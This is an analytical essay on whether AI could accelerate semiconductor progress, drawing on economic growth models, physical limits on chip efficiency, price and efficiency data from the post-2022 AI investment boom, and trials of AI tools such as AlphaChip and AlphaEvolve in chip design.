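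In this example, the relevant r for judging whether AI could speed up chip progress over the next few years is 1.7, not 5. With a cognitive share of 60%, that is barely above the self-acceleration threshold, so each doubling would take about 99% as long as the one before. Rapid acceleration could begin only once the successor technology arrives.

That wait could be long. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates 10 to 15 years from a first research paper to mass production, and that estimate covers only techniques that worked. AI researchers might shorten this, but they would still need to build test devices, measure how they fail and develop the machines to manufacture them. A long-run estimate of r would also be too high if it left out early research on the successor or work on candidates that failed. In the 1970s, companies could restore chip progress quickly because the solutions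 already existed, so the length of the next wait depends partly on how close today's candidates are to production.

### Candidates to replace or extend today's chips

The newest manufacturing processes in 2026, TSMC's 2 nm and Intel's 18A, still build a single layer of silicon transistors. The possible successors closest to production would keep silicon but stack transistors in multiple layers.

Logic circuits pair two types of transistor, one that switches on when its gate voltage is high and one that switches on when it is low. Manufacturers now place them side by side and plan to stack one on top of the other. Stacking could at most halve a circuit's area and so double its density, a gain that takes four to five years at the recent pace. The cost per transistor would fall by less than half, because stacking adds manufacturing steps. If those steps made a wafer 50% more expensive, each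 transistor would be 25% cheaper.

Three-dimensional integration stacks whole layers of circuits or finished chips. Its main benefit is shorter connections. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects energy figures in which one 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Putting memory directly on top of the processor would save much of that energy, but heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones. Each layer of logic also needs its own lithography, unlike the layers of cells in flash.

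Two-dimensional materials, such as molybdenum disulfide, form sheets only a few atoms thick. A gate controls the current in such a thin sheet more completely than in silicon, so a transistor could be shorter without leaking when it is off. Manufacturers would have to grow nearly flawless sheets across whole wafers and connect them to metal without adding much resistance. Even with these materials, transistors could not shrink indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that shrinking will probably stop by the time key dimensions (actual sizes, not node names) reach 0.7 nm, about the width of three silicon atoms.

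Optical and analogue computing would change how the arithmetic works. Optical circuits carry data as light, which avoids the energy needed to charge long wires. But light beams barely affect one another, so switching and storage usually require converting the signal back to electricity. Optical components must also be roughly as large as the wavelength of light, hundreds of times the size of a transistor's smallest features. Analogue circuits can store a neural network's parameters as electrical conductances and multiply by letting current flow through them. This removes much of the data movement, but noise limits the precision, and converting the results to digital form uses energy. Both approaches could more easily help with particular parts of AI work, such as connecting chips or running a trained model, than replace general processors.

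Reversible computing has the highest theoretical limit but the weakest commercial case. Ordinary chips throw away the electrical energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. A reversible circuit would recover most of that energy by switching gradually and never erasing information. Ho and colleagues note that this would need substantial redesign to keep signals synchronized. The circuit would also have to run slowly to save energy, because losses fall roughly in proportion to switching speed. For an AI chip that costs $10,000 a year and uses $500 of electricity, running at half the speed might save half the electricity but would require twice as many chips. The same work would cost about $20,250 instead of $10,500.

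The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* similarly concludes that reversible computing makes more sense in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove. It also dismisses superconducting computers, which need extreme cold and larger components, and quantum computers, which it predicts will help with only a few problems.

The candidates nearest to production therefore offer perhaps one or two doublings each. Those that could offer many more would need new materials, new circuits or new software, and none is close to replacing the general-purpose digital chip.

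### How much room conventional chips have left

Almost all processors use a type of circuit called CMOS. According to Ho and colleagues, modern CMOS processors perform about a quadrillion times as many computations per joule as the ENIAC computer of 1946, or 50 doublings. They estimate that CMOS can improve about another 200-fold (between seven and eight doublings), with a range of 50- to 1,000-fold (six to ten doublings).

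The estimate starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is temperature. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^−21 because they omit the factor ln 2, which hardly affects the result.) A switch that used so little energy would make constant errors, because random thermal motion could flip it. Reliable switching probably takes 10 to 100 times as much, and the paper uses a wide range of 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules.

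Ho and colleagues then estimate how many transistors must switch for one 4-bit operation. A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch at any time, so the lower bound is 30. Real processors also need circuits for control, so the upper bound is 3,000. Together these ranges give a central estimate of 1.9 × 10^16 operations per joule for the transistors alone.

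Wires lower the limit further. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length, and the energy per unit of length has barely changed as chips have shrunk. Better insulators could cut that energy by a factor of about four at most. Transistors that are switched off also leak energy. With all three sources of loss included, the estimated limit is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. Nvidia's B200, which performs 2 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second at roughly 1,000 watts, is more than 200 times less efficient.

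The result assumes 4-bit numbers, temperatures like today's and no recovery of energy from switching. The limit would be higher with shorter numbers or reversible circuits, and lower for work that needs longer numbers. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years, as it has for leading AI chips, a 200-fold improvement would take about 15 years. In the accelerating case with a β of 0.2, which starts at the same pace, the first seven doublings would take less than five years.

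Davidson and colleagues similarly estimate that chip technology can improve about 100-fold within the current approach, and about a millionfold in total if it comes close to the Landauer limit. A millionfold improvement on the B200 would leave each operation only enough energy to erase about 17 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds that reversible computing could go further.

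These limits apply to operations per joule, while the feedback loop depends on operations per dollar. Electricity is about 5% of the yearly cost of running an AI chip, so cheaper manufacturing could still cut costs after efficiency stopped improving. At today's efficiency, even free chips would reduce the total cost only 21-fold. If efficiency also rose 200-fold, operations per dollar could increase at most about 4,200-fold, or 12 doublings.

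### How r falls near a ceiling

An exponent β that stays constant implies that chips can improve forever, so the idea production function needs an extra factor to represent a physical limit. One option is to multiply the growth rate by 1 − A/A_max, where A_max is the ceiling. This factor is close to 1 until chips are nearly as good as they can be. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the returns parameter becomes:

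r = 1 ÷ (0.2 + A/(A_max − A))

A ceiling might also slow progress much earlier, because engineers use up the easiest improvements first. The second option is to make the growth rate proportional to D, the number of doublings left. In that case:

r = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 1.44/D)

| Improvement still possible | Doublings left | r if progress slows only near the ceiling | r if progress slows with each doubling |
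|---|---|---|---|
| 200-fold | 7.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 32-fold | 5 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 8-fold | 3 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 4-fold | 2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 2-fold | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both versions fall towards zero, but they differ greatly while many doublings remain, and no physical law determines which is right. The second gives an r of about 3.3 for 2009, when roughly 14 doublings remained. That is within the range of 2.3 to 3.8 that most measures of chip progress gave for the years around 2009, although the end of rising clock speeds could explain the same slowdown.

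With a cognitive share of 60%, acceleration stops when r falls to about 1.7. If chips start with room to improve 200-fold, they would by then be about 57 times better in the first version and 16 times better in the second. If the ceiling were the Landauer limit instead, about 20 doublings would remain, and r today would be 5.0 in the first version and 3.7 in the second.

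## The investment boom since 2022 as a test

Past trends can't show whether more research makes chips improve faster, because research effort and chip quality both rose at fairly steady rates for decades. The AI boom broke that pattern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. AI developers and cloud companies bought far more AI chips, and chip designers spent part of the income on research. Demand rose because AI models had become useful, not because the next chip had become harder to design. The boom is therefore close to an experiment, though it has only one trial and no control group.

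The boom could also provide an estimate of λ, the exponent for parallel research. Data from steady growth can identify only the ratio λ/β, but a sudden rise in research effort affects the growth rate through λ before diminishing returns build up.

### What the simple model predicts

Under the idea production function, tripling research effort overnight triples the growth rate of chip technology if λ is 1 and multiplies it by about 2.2 (3^0.7) if λ is 0.7.

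The table applies this to the 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar on leading AI chips. The last column includes diminishing returns, using the r of 3.9 from the long-run trend, and assumes that effort keeps growing by 6.8% a year after tripling.

| λ | Growth rate multiplied by | Initial improvement per year | Initial doubling time | Improvement over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
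| 0 (research has no effect) | 1.0 | 30% | 2.6 years | 2.2-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 50% | 1.7 years | 3.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 76% | 1.2 years | 4.8-fold |
| 1 | 3.0 | 120% | 11 months | 7.4-fold |

These effects would be hard to miss, but the table assumes that new research improves the chips on sale immediately.

### How much of the money went to research

Epoch AI's estimates of spending on 24 types of AI chip, in constant 2025 dollars, add up to $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase. Most of this money went to making the chips and to the sellers' profits. In the year to October 2025, Nvidia's revenue rose by 62%, while its operating expenses, which include research, rose by 36% (NVIDIA, 2025).

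Spending on data centres, memory contracts and factory capacity is also separate from research. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia had committed to $390 billion of future supplies by October 2026, about 16 times its annual rate of research spending that spring. These commitments will increase the number of chips produced without necessarily improving their design or performance.

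At its growth rate in the year to April 2026, Nvidia's research budget would triple in 2.4 years, but the rest of the industry's research grew more slowly. If AI chip designers do half of the relevant research and triple it, while manufacturers, memory makers and toolmakers raise theirs by 50%, total research rises only 2.1-fold. This total is a product of the two groups' increases, weighted by their shares of the research. The model predicts that progress would then be 2.1 times as fast at a λ of 1 and 1.7 times as fast at a λ of 0.7.

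Higher pay would reduce the prediction further. If companies competing for chip engineers had to pay them 50% more, tripling the budget would only double the research effort.

Some of the research effort may also have come from other products. If a company moves engineers from gaming chips to AI chips, AI chips can improve faster without any increase in total research. This would make the boom look more productive than it was, and it can't continue once companies have moved most of their engineers.

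The boom also put much more pressure on memory and packaging than on advanced logic production. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used roughly 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 10% of its advanced logic output, according to Epoch AI. Apple alone probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3 nm family than all four together. The boom is therefore a better test of research on chip design, packaging and memory than of research on smaller transistors.

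### What buyers got for their money

Epoch AI's measure of performance multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long scores the same. The table shows performance per dollar for successive Nvidia chips at roughly their launch prices, on a scale where the H100 at its 2025 price is 1. The P100's value comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective.

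| Chip | Year | Performance per dollar | Improvement per year since the chip above |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.06 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.63 | 78% |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.80 | 13% |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 1.72 | 47% |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 2.30 | 34% |

The fastest progress came before the boom, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores. From the A100 to the GB300, performance per dollar improved by about 30% a year, the same as the long-run trend. The rate varied greatly between generations, so an estimate based on only two chips depends heavily on which two are chosen.

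Epoch AI's own trend estimate is higher. It finds that performance per dollar, averaged over all AI chips sold in each quarter, grew by 49% a year between early 2023 and late 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%. If research effort really tripled and had an immediate effect, 49% growth would imply a λ of about 0.4, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6.

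But the 49% is not directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because it describes the average chip purchased rather than newly released chips. The series starts when buyers were moving to the H100, which was only slightly better value than the A100, and ends after Blackwell chips accounted for most spending. Performance per dollar grew by just 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled within a year. The H100's price also fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raised measured performance per dollar even though the chip was the same.

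Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* covers a longer period and probably gives the better summary. It reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s and that Blackwell continues this pattern.

Google's and Amazon's chips look much cheaper, with the TPU v6e scoring 5.9 and Trainium2 scoring 4.4 on the same scale. Google and Amazon mostly use these chips in their own data centres, so Epoch AI values them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a much larger profit. The data contain only one price for each chip, so they can't show whether Google's and Amazon's designs improved faster during the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, shipments of TPU computing power had doubled in three months while the number of chips rose by about 65%, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average TPU shipped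 was therefore about 20% more powerful because shipments shifted towards newer models, but these figures don't show what those models cost.

### Speed at equal and at lower precision

The choice of number format can make ordinary progress look like acceleration. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the B200, the basic Blackwell chip, performs about 2.3 times as many. When each chip uses the shortest format it supports, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 bits for the B200, the B200 performs 4.5 to 5 times as many operations per second as the H100.

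Published speeds can exaggerate the gain further. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that manufacturers' headline figures usually include the speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. Blackwell's advertised 4-bit speed of 18,000 to 20,000 trillion operations per second is about twice its speed without that shortcut. Comparing the advertised figure with the H100's 8-bit speed without the shortcut would make the gain look nine- or tenfold.

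If a buyer paid $30,000 for an H100 and $35,000 for a B200, operations per dollar nearly doubled at 16 bits and roughly quadrupled at each chip's shortest number format. The extra doubling is useful to AI developers, but it is a one-off gain from shortening numbers from 8 bits to 4.

Energy efficiency is a useful check because it doesn't depend on profit margins or shortages. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) divides each chip's rated power by its speed, which gives 14.14 joules per trillion 16-bit operations for the P100, 1.28 for the A100 and 0.44 for the B200. Rahman's figure for the H100 works out to about 0.71 joules.

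| Step | Years | Efficiency gain at 16 bits | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to A100 | 2016–2020 | 11-fold | 1.2 years |
| A100 to H100 | 2020–2022 | 1.8-fold | 2.4 years |
| H100 to B200 | 2022–2024 | 1.6-fold | 2.9 years |

By this measure, progress slowed slightly after 2022. A single trend line through all the chips does not show this slowdown, because the large gain from tensor cores raises the average. *To Store or To Regenerate?* fits such a line and finds that energy per operation fell 31% a year at 16 bits and 42% a year at the lowest supported precision.

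Chips may have improved faster at the work AI developers need them to do. Memory bandwidth rose from 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100 to 8 on the B200, and bandwidth per dollar roughly doubled in two years, compared with about every ten years before. NVIDIA also reports that Blackwell delivered ten times the throughput per megawatt of its predecessor on a set of tests for running AI models. That gain reflects software, shorter number formats and better connections between chips as well as the chips themselves.

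An index from Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. It combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips to estimate how much work AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) could do on the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This is the best evidence that designers made more progress than peak speeds show, but it can't establish that progress accelerated because there is no similar index for the years before the boom.

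### Margins and production costs

Nvidia's prices are a poor guide to what its chips cost to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* divides the B200's estimated production cost into $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, roughly $1,000 for parts lost when packaging fails, $900 for the two pieces of logic silicon, and the rest for other components. At a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000, the gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) is about 80%. The estimate leaves out research costs.

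When a margin stays constant, prices fall as fast as costs, so even a high margin doesn't hide technical progress. A rising margin makes progress look slower than it is, and a falling margin makes it look faster. If Nvidia's margin had risen from 75% on the A100 to 85% on the H100, a chip with the same production cost would have sold for two-thirds more. Correcting for this would raise the estimate of underlying progress between the two chips from 13% a year to about 46%. The A100's margin is an assumption, but rising margins could explain why the H100 was such poor value at first.

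The margin on individual chips seems to have fallen afterwards. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis put it above 85% for the H100 and at about 80% for the B200. A fall from 85% to 80% makes a chip 25% cheaper at the same production cost. Some of Blackwell's improvement in performance per dollar therefore came from Nvidia keeping less of the price.

Blackwell's gains look smaller when measured against production cost. Epoch AI estimates that the H200, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but more memory, costs $3,480 to make. The B200 costs 1.8 times as much and performs 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations, so it delivers about a quarter more operations per dollar of production cost. One reason is that the B200 gets much of its speed from a second large piece of silicon and needs more memory to supply both pieces with data. Without any packaging losses, the B200 would deliver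 about 45% more operations per dollar than the H200, so the small gain may partly reflect early production problems that the makers have since reduced.

Industry totals also suggest that production improved more slowly than prices. From 2024 to 2025, the computing power of the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data rose about 3.1-fold. Epoch AI estimates that spending on their components rose 2.4-fold, from $22 billion to $52 billion. Computing power per dollar therefore rose by about a third for components, compared with 91% for chip purchases. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover slightly different companies and some components bought in 2025 went into chips sold in 2026.

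HBM accounts for much of the difference. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic silicon's share stayed at about 13%.

Nvidia's accounts cast some doubt on a large fall in margins. Its overall gross margin was 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024, 73.4% a year later and 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. These figures include whole servers and other products, so the margin on processors could still have fallen. Either way, there is no sign that rising margins have hidden rapid technical progress since 2023.

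Production costs also explain most of the gap between Nvidia's chips and Google's. If the B200 were valued at its production cost instead of its selling price, it would score about 9 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with 5.9 for the TPU v6e. This comparison somewhat favours Nvidia, because Google's cost includes its manufacturing partner's profit.

### Faster releases and shortages

Nvidia has shortened the time between generations. The A100, H100 and B200 came out at two-year intervals, but the GB300 followed in 2025 and the next generation, Rubin, in 2026. Chips can come out more often without the technology improving faster, because each step can be smaller. The GB300 was 34% better value than the GB200, whereas the GB200 was more than twice as good as the H100.

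A faster cadence can still raise the average quality of chips on sale, because buyers get the latest improvements sooner. If it made the average chip sold half a year newer, performance per dollar would rise by about 14% at the usual pace of improvement. This gain happens only once, but it looks like faster growth while the change is under way.

New chips also replace old ones quickly. In Epoch AI's data, the GB200 accounted for 20% of spending in its first quarter on sale and 47% in the next. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Rubin's share of sales was similar to the GB200's at the same stage, though in dollars it was the fastest product launch in Nvidia's history, as the company said.

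Shortages distort prices in the other direction. Epoch AI reports that advanced logic, packaging and HBM have been in tight supply since 2023. When buyers compete for too few chips, sellers have little reason to pass on lower costs. Shortages can also lead designers to choose designs that can be made in volume over better ones. The better designs that come from extra research might then not reach buyers until suppliers build more capacity.

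The boom also tested whether chips get cheaper mainly because factories learn from making more of them. Output of AI chips rose enormously, and Blackwell's packaging yields improved with practice, but computing power per dollar of production cost did not rise sharply. This is some evidence against the view that production experience drives most progress. The test is weak for logic manufacturing, where AI chips were still a small part of total output.

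### No clear acceleration so far

Up to the end of 2025, the data fit the long-run trend better than a tripling of the growth rate. Performance per dollar improved by about 30% a year from the A100 to the GB300, and energy efficiency at 16 bits improved slightly more slowly after 2022 than just before. The estimate of 49% a year for average purchases is consistent with a modest acceleration, but even the top of its range, 66%, is below the 76% the model predicts at a λ of 0.7. The evidence for slowing is also weak, since it depends on a few chips and rough estimates of production costs.

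This result rules out a large, immediate effect from research that tripled in 2023. It doesn't rule out high returns, because research grew by less than purchases did and most of the increase came too late to affect Blackwell. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, says that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. That work follows decisions about the chip's architecture and precedes testing and manufacturing. The GB200 was already on sale in late 2024, so Nvidia must have made many of the important decisions before it had much money from the boom.

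### When a delayed effect should appear

Rubin is the first Nvidia generation that could have benefited substantially from research paid for by the boom. In May 2026, the analysts Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) described it as a large step forward in performance relative to the total cost of owning and running the system, but it had not yet shipped in volume and few customers had used it. Epoch AI's series on performance per dollar ends in 2025 and does not include Rubin.

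Rubin's prices will need careful interpretation because they can change even if the technology doesn't. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027. If production costs stayed the same, that would mean a price drop of about 11%. Expensive memory could instead raise prices.

The chips released from 2027 to 2029 should provide a stronger test. Nvidia's research spending rose 58% in the year to April 2026. If designs take two or three years to reach customers, most of the effects of that increase would appear in 2028 and 2029. Suppose the faster progress starts from the GB300's score of 2.3 at the end of 2025. On the old trend, new chips would score about 5 by the end of 2028. If research effort had tripled, they would score about 11 at a λ of 0.7 and 17 at a λ of 1. With the more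 realistic 2.1-fold rise, they would score about 8 and 10, respectively. If the faster progress started later, chips would reach these scores later.

These differences are larger than the likely effect of changing margins. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 70%, prices would drop by only 17% at the same production cost. A score of 8 or more at equal precision, with a similar improvement in energy efficiency, would therefore be good evidence that extra design research speeds up progress. A score near 5 would suggest that λ is low or that progress depends mainly on slower research elsewhere in the industry.

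Research on manufacturing will take longer to show results. Basic research usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from a first paper to mass production, so if the boom began paying for such research in 2023, the first results would arrive between 2033 and 2038. Improvements to processes already under development could arrive sooner, but a test that ends in 2028 would still capture only part of their effect.

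## Trials of AI in chip research and the work it cannot replace

The boom mostly paid for more human engineers and their equipment, but the feedback loop requires AI systems to do the research themselves. AI systems have done parts of it since 2020, mainly in chip design, where software can score a design without anyone having to make the chip.

### Google's chip placement system

Google's AlphaChip system arranges a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory. One section of a chip can contain hundreds of macros. Their positions affect how long the wires are, and therefore how fast the chip runs and how much power it uses.

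AlphaChip places one macro at a time on a grid. Another program then positions the smaller circuits and scores the layout on wire length, component density and wiring congestion. AlphaChip learns from these scores by trial and error (reinforcement learning), training first on sections of earlier chips. In *Nature* in 2021, its developers claimed that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in under six hours. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares this with weeks or months of human work.

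Google has used these layouts in manufactured chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts AlphaChip layouts in three versions of Google's AI processor, the TPU: 10 in the v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium. It also counts seven in a general-purpose processor. AlphaChip's layouts had 3.2% shorter wires than those of Google's engineers on the v5e and 6.2% shorter wires on Trillium, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. Google says that AlphaChip also sped up the design cycle, but gives no figure for whole chips.

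### Challenges to AlphaChip

Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip beats conventional software. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and applies a stricter test over time for which ones to keep. Goldie and colleagues objected that the first version of this re-test had skipped the practice stage (pre-training), used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience as the original work, stopped training too early and relied on old manufacturing nodes. They said that on one processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without practice to approach the results it could reach in six hours with practice.

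Cheng and colleagues later repeated the work to answer these objections. They started from Google's pre-trained model, trained it for up to twice as long as Google suggested, and added 7 nm designs. They compared the methods on nine combinations of design and manufacturing process. Simulated annealing got a better score than AlphaChip in six, while AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in six. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight. On the larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases.

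The table shows the results for one of the larger designs, a four-core processor at 45 nm.

| Method | Total wire length | Power | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 21,507 processor-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 896 processor-hours |
| Human expert | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | Under 12 hours of work |
| Cadence's program | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 2.6 processor-hours |

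AlphaChip's layout has 28% more wire than the human expert's but uses only 2% more power. On that evidence, the 6.2% reduction in wire on Trillium probably cut power use by less than 1%.

The two sides tested different chips, so neither can refute the other. Google's results come from TPU designs that it keeps secret. Goldie and colleagues report a blind internal study from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, not counting ties, but licence terms prevent them from publishing the comparison. They also suggest that newer commercial programs may have copied AlphaChip's ideas. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the 2019 version of Cadence's program produced a layout with 13% less wire than AlphaChip's on the one design where Cheng and colleagues tried it.

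Both groups have a stake in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped develop AlphaChip, and Kahng was the senior researcher behind a rival placement program. *Nature* investigated complaints about the original paper and upheld the paper in 2024. The evidence shows that AI can do this step well enough for a leading company to manufacture the result, but it doesn't show that AI outperforms the best conventional software. Others are still trying to reach expert quality. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the score from expert layouts, since a good layout also depends on factors such as power delivery.

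### AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's chips

AlphaEvolve, another Google system, uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and automatic tests to select the best versions. It can work on chips because engineers describe circuits in code, usually Verilog, which other software turns into logic gates. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices, and that the change would go into a future TPU. But the software that produces the gates found the same saving independently, so this change probably did little for the finished chip.

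A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) made a larger claim. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. Google did not publish how much area or power the circuit saved. Google also said that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding which data a chip should keep in its fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. Google reported this time saving without a controlled comparison.

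AlphaEvolve's best-documented saving on Google's hardware costs came from a software change. A better way to assign jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, which makes computing cheaper but does not improve chip technology.

### Language models on hardware benchmarks

AI agents do well on short design exercises. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) reports that two systems built around language models each solved about 90% of VerilogEval, a set of 156 small circuits. On ChipBench, a harder benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 30.7% on its own with one attempt per problem. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so that score is out of date.

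Longer tasks remain harder. The CVDP benchmark includes finding bugs and checking designs, and some of its problems require an agent to edit files and run engineering tools. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) says that the best models scored relatively low on CVDP in early 2026. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) tested freely available models and found that none could reliably design complex state machines (circuits whose next step depends on what they have done before) unless given a structure to follow.

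Scores also depend on how strictly the benchmark checks the answers. Most benchmarks simulate the circuit on selected inputs, which can miss errors on others. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) instead requires a formal proof that the circuit behaves exactly like a reference design. Even reference designs can fail. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) used 202 tasks, and the reference designs for only 195 of them passed both simulation and conversion into gates. Results for agents that check designs are also hard to compare because earlier systems used different tools and tests, as *AgentDV* (2026) notes.

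Improving a circuit is closer to research than writing one from a description. *EvolVE* (2026) used a language model to search for better versions of a human-designed circuit for multiplying matrices. The best version took 12% less time and used 7% less area, so it did about 22% more work per unit of area in the same time. But the starting point was a benchmark design, not a commercial processor that specialists had already optimised.

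Companies that sell design software claim much larger gains. Wang (2026) reports in *Between Spark and Silicon* that Synopsys claims to produce checked circuit code up to 50 times faster and that Cadence claims to have cut one checking loop from five weeks to less than a day. These figures cover selected tasks and use different baselines, and neither measures how much sooner a whole chip was ready. None of the benchmark scores depends on whether a manufactured chip works.

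### Lithography and factory control

In chip manufacturing, AI and faster computing have mostly sped up calculations rather than physical steps. Light blurs very small features when it prints them, so engineers must calculate a distorted mask pattern that will print as the intended one. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys made some of these calculations 40 to 60 times faster, according to Wang. They did so largely by moving the work to graphics processors, so better chips can help chipmakers even without AI doing the research. Google DeepMind says that the lithography company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations several times faster. Neither project made the lithography machines faster.

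Gains on the factory floor are much smaller. Wang cites an industry analysis that links AI to 3–5% more output from equipment in selected applications. A fab may gain nothing from this if another machine is the bottleneck. Better production control also may not help engineers develop the next process.

### What each step of chip research requires

The trials cluster in the steps that need the least physical work.

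| Step | Thinking and computing | Wafers, tools and waiting | AI results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choosing processors, memory and number formats; simulating programs | Little before the first chip | Memory rules found in two days instead of months |
| Circuit design | Writing and improving circuit code | Little before the first chip | High scores on small exercises; a circuit in Google's next TPUs |
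| Verification | Simulating circuits, proving properties, finding bugs | Testing the first chips; making corrected ones | Large claims from software vendors |
| Layout | Placing circuits and wires; checking timing | Little before mask-making | 50 AlphaChip layouts in three TPU generations |
| Process development | Planning experiments, analysing defects | Test wafers, pilot lines, weeks of processing | Faster mask calculations |
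| Tool development | Designing optics, mechanics and control software | Building prototypes and testing them in fabs | Faster lithography simulation |
| Materials | Predicting properties, choosing candidates | Making samples, testing how they age | Faster simulation of atoms |

Engineers do most verification on computers, but simulation misses some errors, which then appear in the fabricated chip. In a 2024 industry survey cited by Wang, only 14% of projects got a chip that worked correctly on the first attempt, and 75% ran late. The survey had a commercial sponsor and relied on what companies reported, but it suggests that most chips go through the fab more than once before they are ready.

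### Is the cognitive share 60%?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that thinking and design work make up 60% of the input to hardware research. Company accounts don't separate this work from physical experiments, but the industry's research spending allows a rough check. In 2019, 53% of that spending went to chip design, 3% to design software, and about 44% to everything else, mainly manufacturing, equipment and basic research.

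Physical items such as masks seem to make up a fairly small share of the cost of designing a chip. Designing a 3 nm chip costs about $872 million, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, while a set of masks at 14 nm cost at most $18 million. Even if a 3 nm set cost three times as much and the chip needed two sets, masks would account for 12% of the design cost. Prototypes and test equipment would add to that share.

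Suppose that thinking makes up 70% of design spending, all of design software spending and 20% of everything else. The cognitive share is then 49%. If thinking makes up 90% of design spending and 50% of everything else, the share is 73%. These percentages are guesses, but they show that 60% is reasonable for the industry as a whole. For self-acceleration, r would have to exceed about 2.0 if the share is 49%, or about 1.4 if it is 73%.

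Some spending fits neither category neatly. For example, design companies simulate chips on large computer systems before making them. Better chips make these simulations cheaper, so for the feedback loop they belong on the cognitive side, even though they aren't human thinking.

The 60% figure is less suitable for individual parts of the industry. If thinking makes up only 20–50% of manufacturing research, a feedback loop that depended on that research alone would need an r of 2 to 5 to accelerate. This higher threshold would matter most if the one-off gains in design were nearly used up.

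### When physical work limits the speed

An activity's share of spending can differ from its share of the time a project takes. A design company may spend almost all its money on engineers and computers and still wait 12 to 20 weeks for its first chips, and extra thinking cannot shorten that wait.

Suppose that a project spends 60% of its time on thinking and 40% on physical work, one after the other. If thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

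1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/s)

However large s gets, the 40% still takes as long as before, so the project can never become more than 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4). The weighted product from growth theory has no such limit, because with a cognitive share of 60%, multiplying the thinking by s multiplies research input by s^0.6.

| Increase in thinking | Project speed if physical time is fixed | Research input in the weighted product |
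|---|---|---|
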